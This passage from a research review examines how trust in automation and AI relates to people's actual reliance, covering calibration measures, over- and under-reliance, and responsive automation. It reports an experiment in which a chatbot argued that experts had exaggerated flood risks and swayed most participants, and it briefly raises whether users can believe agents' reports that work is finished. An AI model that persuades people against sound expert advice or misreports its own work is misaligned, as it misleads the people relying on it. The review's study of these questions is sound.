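In later experiments, the AI adapted to people's trust ratings. When trust was 4 or lower, it added a short explanation supporting its answer, which reduced people's tendency to reject correct advice by 13% to 31%. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong, and the tendency to accept wrong advice fell by 10% to 23%. Giving explanations on every problem worked less well, and doctors who got a supporting explanation every time became less accurate.

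Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays without explanations. A forced ten-second pause before the final answer made people with high trust less likely to accept wrong advice. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking had little effect on people with low trust. This second result makes it less likely that the supporting explanations worked only by slowing people down, although participants had to wait longer, 15 seconds, after seeing those explanations.

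The explanations and pauses changed what people did even when they started with the same level of trust, so trust was not the only influence on their decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's behavior, but couldn't reliably identify when trust was low or high.

Other studies with repeated ratings found little or no link. In Holland and colleagues' experiment at Dalhousie, the switch fraction drifted with the aid's reliability while trust ratings stayed level. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators completed four five-minute trials of simulated flight tasks and filled in the Jian scale after each. Their scores didn't predict how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on themselves, or whether they switched it on when prompted.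 With so few people, though, a modest link would have been easy to miss.

### Alarms and silence

Another way to study the link is to vary a system's errors and test whether trust explains the change in behavior. In this pattern, called mediation, errors lower trust, and lower trust reduces reliance. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested for it with 88 people who flew a simulator while responding to a warning system. The system tended to give false alarms for some people and to miss real problems for others. Everyone used both a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable version.

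More false alarms changed how often people complied with alarms, and trust ratings explained part of this effect. More misses changed how often people relied on silence, but the evidence favored trust playing no role in this effect. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which describes an experiment with the same design, suggests this is because trust matters when a person faces an obvious choice and recognizes a risk. An alarm interrupts people and makes them choose, but they can let silence pass without deciding anything.

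In the group that faced high risk, false alarms also affected reliance on silence through trust in the system's process. In Patton's review, all nine correlations between trust and reliance on silence were positive, while four of the ten between trust and compliance were negative. These correlations reflect differences between people, so they don't contradict the mediation result, but they are a reason not to conclude that trust matters only for compliance.

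Mediation also doesn't prove that trust caused the behavior, because the experimenters varied the errors, not trust itself. People may have kept a rough count of false alarms and used it both to rate the system and to decide whether to respond. In an earlier experiment with 44 people, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, 2013) found that trust explained part of reliability's effect on how often people agreed with the system, but not its effect on how fast they reacted.

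### Advice from chatbots

The link between trust and reliance also looks weak in experiments with conversational AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city's flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Depending on the chatbot's style, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. People who thought the chatbot competent were somewhat more likely to reject the budget (a standardized coefficient of .21, where 0 means no link), but emotional trust, roughly a feeling of security about the chatbot, made no detectable difference. People who described themselves as more knowledgeable about AI thought the chatbot less competent but followed it more.

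*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, .425, between answers to a trust questionnaire and following an AI's recommendations. But it also reports negative correlations, from −.17 to −.35, for three separate groups in the experiment. Without an explanation for the change of sign, the .425 is weak evidence.

When people choose between two sources of help, they can rely more on the one they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but said they turned to AI more often. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person, and AI was private and always available. The sample is tiny and the researchers didn't observe the students' use of AI, but these reasons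 are plausible and have little to do with whether an answer is likely to be right. People who prefer AI also don't necessarily act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed incentivized behavior.

### Why trust and reliance diverge

Workload can change how much people rely on automation even when their trust stays the same. Patton cites several experiments in which people relied on automation more as their tasks became harder, though a few found the opposite. In a study of aviators by Ranes and colleagues, workload ratings averaged 20.8 when the aviators accepted a prompt to switch on the automation and 15.9 when they didn't. Workload also complicates the use of eye movements to measure trust, because busier people may look at the automated task less simply because they have less time. In two experiments that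 Patton reviewed, busier people looked at the automated task less, though their trust was unchanged in one and had fallen in the other.

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, which may differ among people who trust the automation equally. In Patton's experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Patton also cites a 1995 study by Riley in which self-confidence influenced people's use of automation but was a poor predictor of how well they did the task.

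People also use automation to save effort. The aviators could switch it on for four tasks in each trial. They did so 59 out of 68 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking a target, which both need continual attention, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring the system. One trust score per trial can't explain these differences, because the same aviator made all four choices within the same five minutes. Using automation can take effort too. In a study that Patton cites, people with seven hours of training changed the level of automation more often than beginners, partly because changing it had become mentally easier.

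People sometimes rely on automation because they have no good alternative. One student Pal and colleagues interviewed called AI "terrible at math" but used it when stuck at two in the morning, because nobody else was available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also notes that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. This fits Hoff and Bashir's condition that trust guides reliance more when people are free to decide.

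*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) notes that the short form of the Jian scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system, which is not the same as relying on it. The timing of the questionnaire also matters. When it comes after the task, as it did for the aviators and for Yazan and colleagues' participants, reliance may also affect reported trust. Someone who has just followed a chatbot's advice may justify the decision by rating the chatbot as competent. A single rating at the end also can't show whether trust rose and fell during the task, which is why Kohn and colleagues, in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, consider infrequent rating scales poorly suited to trust that changes.

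Asking people about their trust more often creates a different problem. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned whether an AI had been right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate didn't change at all. Some people may have learned nothing from the feedback, while others may have changed their minds by a point or two and not bothered to move the slider.

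## Should research and design aim at trust or at reliance?

Trust ratings predict reliance only weakly across people, with an average correlation of .15, so researchers could record what people do instead of asking about trust. They would learn more about whether people use a system well, but less about why they don't. Whether they measure trust or reliance, they would still have the difficult task of deciding how much is appropriate.

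### The case for trust

Lee and See argued that trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully. Passengers don't inspect a driverless taxi's software before getting in, for example. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, distinguish delegating to a system in this way from cooperating with it, where a person sees each recommendation and can reject it. A taxi passenger can only accept or refuse the whole system, so they have little more than a general opinion of it to act on.

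Researchers can also ask about trust before anyone has used a system. A hospital about to buy diagnostic software has no behavior to record yet, but it can survey its radiologists and learn that they expect the software to miss tumors. It can then show them test results or reconsider the purchase. The weak correlations between trust and reliance suggest that such a survey will often mispredict what individual radiologists later do, though it may still reveal what worries them.

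Trust may also explain behavior. Suppose two nurses ignore an alarm that turns out to be real. One has stopped believing the alarm, and the other is busy with another patient. Their behavior is the same, but fewer false alarms would help the first nurse and an extra colleague would help the second.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi, et al., 2024) gives the example of Mary, who doubts her GPS but uses it because she doesn't know the way. If the GPS is good, she is right to use it even though her distrust is mistaken. Then she recognizes a landmark and switches off the GPS, although it was working well. A researcher who recorded only her behavior in the first half of the trip would have missed her mistaken distrust.

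These explanations work only if trust affects behavior, and the evidence for that is mixed. Someone who defends trust as the aim can reply that many experiments never created the conditions for trust. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that experiments did not fully include the elements that define trust, such as vulnerability. A participant who loses nothing by following bad advice is hardly vulnerable, so the experiment may measure something other than trust. But the same objection applies to low-stakes experiments in which trust did predict reliance.

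### The case for reliance

A wrong diagnosis from software harms a patient if the doctor acts on it, whether or not the doctor trusts the software. Trust questionnaires record beliefs, and *Beyond AI Literacy* points out that beliefs are not direct evidence that someone can complete a task correctly.

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not be enough, because a user who knows how often an AI is right still has to work out which of its answers are wrong. Lee and See's concept of specificity could address this problem, since users could trust the AI less on the kinds of question it handles badly. To check this, researchers would have to ask users about their trust for each kind of question, or even each answer. Recording which answers users accepted would be simpler.

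People also rely on automation for reasons other than trust, such as saving effort, so Mehrotra and colleagues think questionnaires capture trust as a belief better than behavior does. This is a good objection to using reliance as a measure of trust, but a weaker one to measuring reliance for its own sake, because a patient's outcome, for example, doesn't depend on why the doctor accepted an automated diagnosis.

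In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis argue for measuring appropriate reliance, which means following the automation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. They distinguish this from both trust and the amount of reliance. A user who starts accepting more advice may have become better at using the system or just less careful.

### Why the amount of reliance is not enough

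Suppose two users, A and B, each answer a series of two-choice questions with an AI, and each disagrees with it 40 times. In both cases, the user is right in 20 of the disagreements and the AI is right in the other 20. User A switches to 16 of the AI's right answers and 4 of its wrong ones. User B switches to 4 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

A and B both have a switch fraction of 50%, but A gains 12 correct answers overall and B loses 12. To tell them apart, researchers can measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Schemmer and colleagues proposed a related pair of measures in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

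| Measure | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Relative self-reliance | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| Under-reliance when they disagree | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Over-reliance when they disagree | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Net change in correct answers | 16 − 4 = +12 | 4 − 16 = −12 |

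Researchers need both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, while someone who never switches has the opposite scores. In this example, neither person's total number of correct answers would change.

Ten of the 22 studies used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten used an older one, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. Suppose A and the AI also gave the same wrong answer to 12 other questions, and A kept those answers. On the older count, A over-relied on 16 of the AI's 32 wrong answers, or 50%, although the AI had misled A only four times. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out the 12 shared errors. This avoids blaming the AI for mistakes that A had already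 made, but it hides any harm if the AI's agreement discouraged A from checking. The remaining two used a third approach, judging whether the AI's influence helped or harmed for every combination of right and wrong answers.

High scores on the paired measures don't guarantee the best results. Suppose the AI had been right in 35 of the 40 disagreements and A had kept the same 80% rates. A would have gained 28 correct answers and lost one, a net gain of 27. Someone who switched every time would have gained 35 and lost five, a net gain of 30. Always switching gives better results than A's rates whenever the AI is right in more than 80% of disagreements.

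Raees and Papangelis do not count such blanket acceptance as appropriate, because the person is merely complying with the system. But if we study reliance because outcomes matter, 30 extra correct answers are better than 27. There are still reasons to prefer A's behavior. A gave up a right answer for a wrong one only once, while the other person did so five times, and such errors might be especially harmful. People who always accept an AI's answers may also lose the skill to do the task themselves. Researchers who care about these errors or about loss of skill need to measure them separately.

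The paired measures also require an initial answer, which participants gave before seeing the advice in 20 of the 22 studies. Many chatbot users ask the chatbot first and never form an answer of their own. Requiring an initial answer may change how they treat the advice. The measures suit questions with a single right answer better than a chatbot's draft report, which may be good in some parts and wrong in others.

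People who use AI agents to carry out tasks face further decisions, such as how much access to give the agents, when to stop them, and whether to believe their reports that the work is finished. *Beyond AI Literacy* reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test of how well a person handles the full set of such decisions.

### How much trust is the right amount?

To judge whether someone's trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with what the system can do. Suppose a person rates their trust at 5 out of 7 and the system is 85% accurate. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, and treating 1 as zero on the scale gives 67%, but the person didn't give either figure as an estimate of the system's accuracy. The problem is worse with the Jian scale, because its items on integrity and security don't obviously correspond to accuracy.

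In 96 papers, Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of judging whether people's trust matches a system's reliability. The most common was to check whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This shows whether they can tell the systems apart, but they may still trust both too much. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that trust can also be too low, even if it rises when a nearly perfect system becomes perfect.

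Some researchers instead calculated how closely trust followed changes in reliability. A high correlation doesn't prove good calibration either. If someone's trust falls from 7 to 2 whenever reliability falls from 90% to 80%, the correlation is perfect, but the person may be overreacting every time.

In 18 papers, researchers compared behavior with an ideal. Jensen and colleagues, for example, asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or leave to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate. Depending on the aid's reliability, delegating 18 images could be too many and delegating 10 too few. Of the three methods, only this one identifies excess or deficiency directly, and it does so by measuring reliance.

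Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar variety of methods in 65 papers. Nearly 40% compared people's reported trust with the system's capabilities, about 26% used behavior, and nearly 20% used both. The rest had no user study. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with behavioral measures. This may help explain a person's decisions, but questionnaire scores and accuracy would still be in different units.

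A simpler solution is to ask people how many of the system's next 100 answers they expect to be right. Their estimate can be compared directly with the system's accuracy. But the question covers only what Lee and See call performance, and a person could give the right number while being wrong about how the system works or whose interests it serves.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, proposed thresholds for a nine-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. They suggest that scores up to 2.30 indicate undertrust, scores from 2.31 to 3.60 are adequate, and scores of 3.61 or more indicate overtrust. They surveyed 938 people, who watched a video about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments, then filled in the questionnaire and chose a phrase to describe their trust. The researchers merged neighboring phrases until the scores of the remaining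 four groups differed reliably. They set the overtrust threshold just below the average score of about 3.7 in the group labeled "I trust it completely".

This calculation did not take system performance into account. A person scores 4.0 by agreeing with every favorable statement and disagreeing with both statements about risk, and that score counts as overtrust whether the system fails once in a million uses or once in three. The thresholds also don't separate the groups well. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that more than 40% of the most trusting group in the larger survey would fall in the adequate range. Beltrão and colleagues describe the ranges as a starting point for interpretation and acknowledge that setting them involved a lot of subjective judgment. Researchers can use the ranges to decide whom to interview further, but not to determine whether anyone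 trusts a system too much.

### Is trust a folk model?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors often relies on folk models, everyday ideas about the mind that sound like explanations but can't be proved wrong. Their main example was complacency toward automation. If an investigator says a pilot missed a failure because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed failure, the investigator has just given the event another name. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on performance, which they can observe, instead of inferring states of mind. "She relied on the automation because she overtrusted it" has the same fault when her reliance is the only evidence of overtrust.

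Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). They described a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure them through behavior, physiological signals and self-reports. They also argued that all three are distinct from performance, so a researcher need not infer a pilot's state of mind from the pilot's mistake.

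Chancey and colleagues' experiment with alarms supports this reply. They measured trust separately from behavior, and it helped to explain compliance but probably not reliance on silence. A hypothesis about trust can therefore fail. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to researchers who infer trust from use alone, or who collect several measures of trust and then report the one that fits. The latter is easy to do because two questionnaires can give different results in the same experiment.

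In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make the broader criticism that human factors treats people as components of a work system. Much calibration research fits this description, because researchers take the machine as given and try to adjust the person's trust to it.

### Automation that responds to people

In *Trusting Automation* (2023), Erin Chiou and John Lee, the Lee of Lee and See, argue that designers should make automation responsive, so that people can influence what it does as well as be influenced by it, rather than maximize trust or merely calibrate it. They think this matters more as automation becomes more capable and works alongside people whose goals may conflict with its own. They suggest that responsiveness and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more in such settings than reliability and reliance.

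For example, suppose scheduling software in a warehouse keeps giving one worker the heaviest jobs. A worker with well-calibrated trust knows the software doesn't account for fatigue and overrides it when necessary. If the software were responsive, the worker could explain the problem and the software would change the schedule, perhaps after checking how the change would affect everyone else.

Okamura and Yamada's system adapted its messages to correct the user. In an experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, it gave a cue only when someone relied on it too much or too little, and people did better with these cues than with constant information about its performance. Chiou and Lee go further, because they also want the user to be able to correct the system.

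Responsiveness has its own risks. A scheduler that gives way to whoever complains most may be unfair to other workers, and a medical system that gives way to a mistaken doctor may harm a patient. Designers would still need to know when the person is right, the same problem that makes appropriate reliance difficult. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that researchers have done little work on people's ability to contest or change an AI's assistance, so it would also be hard to test whether a system is responsive enough.
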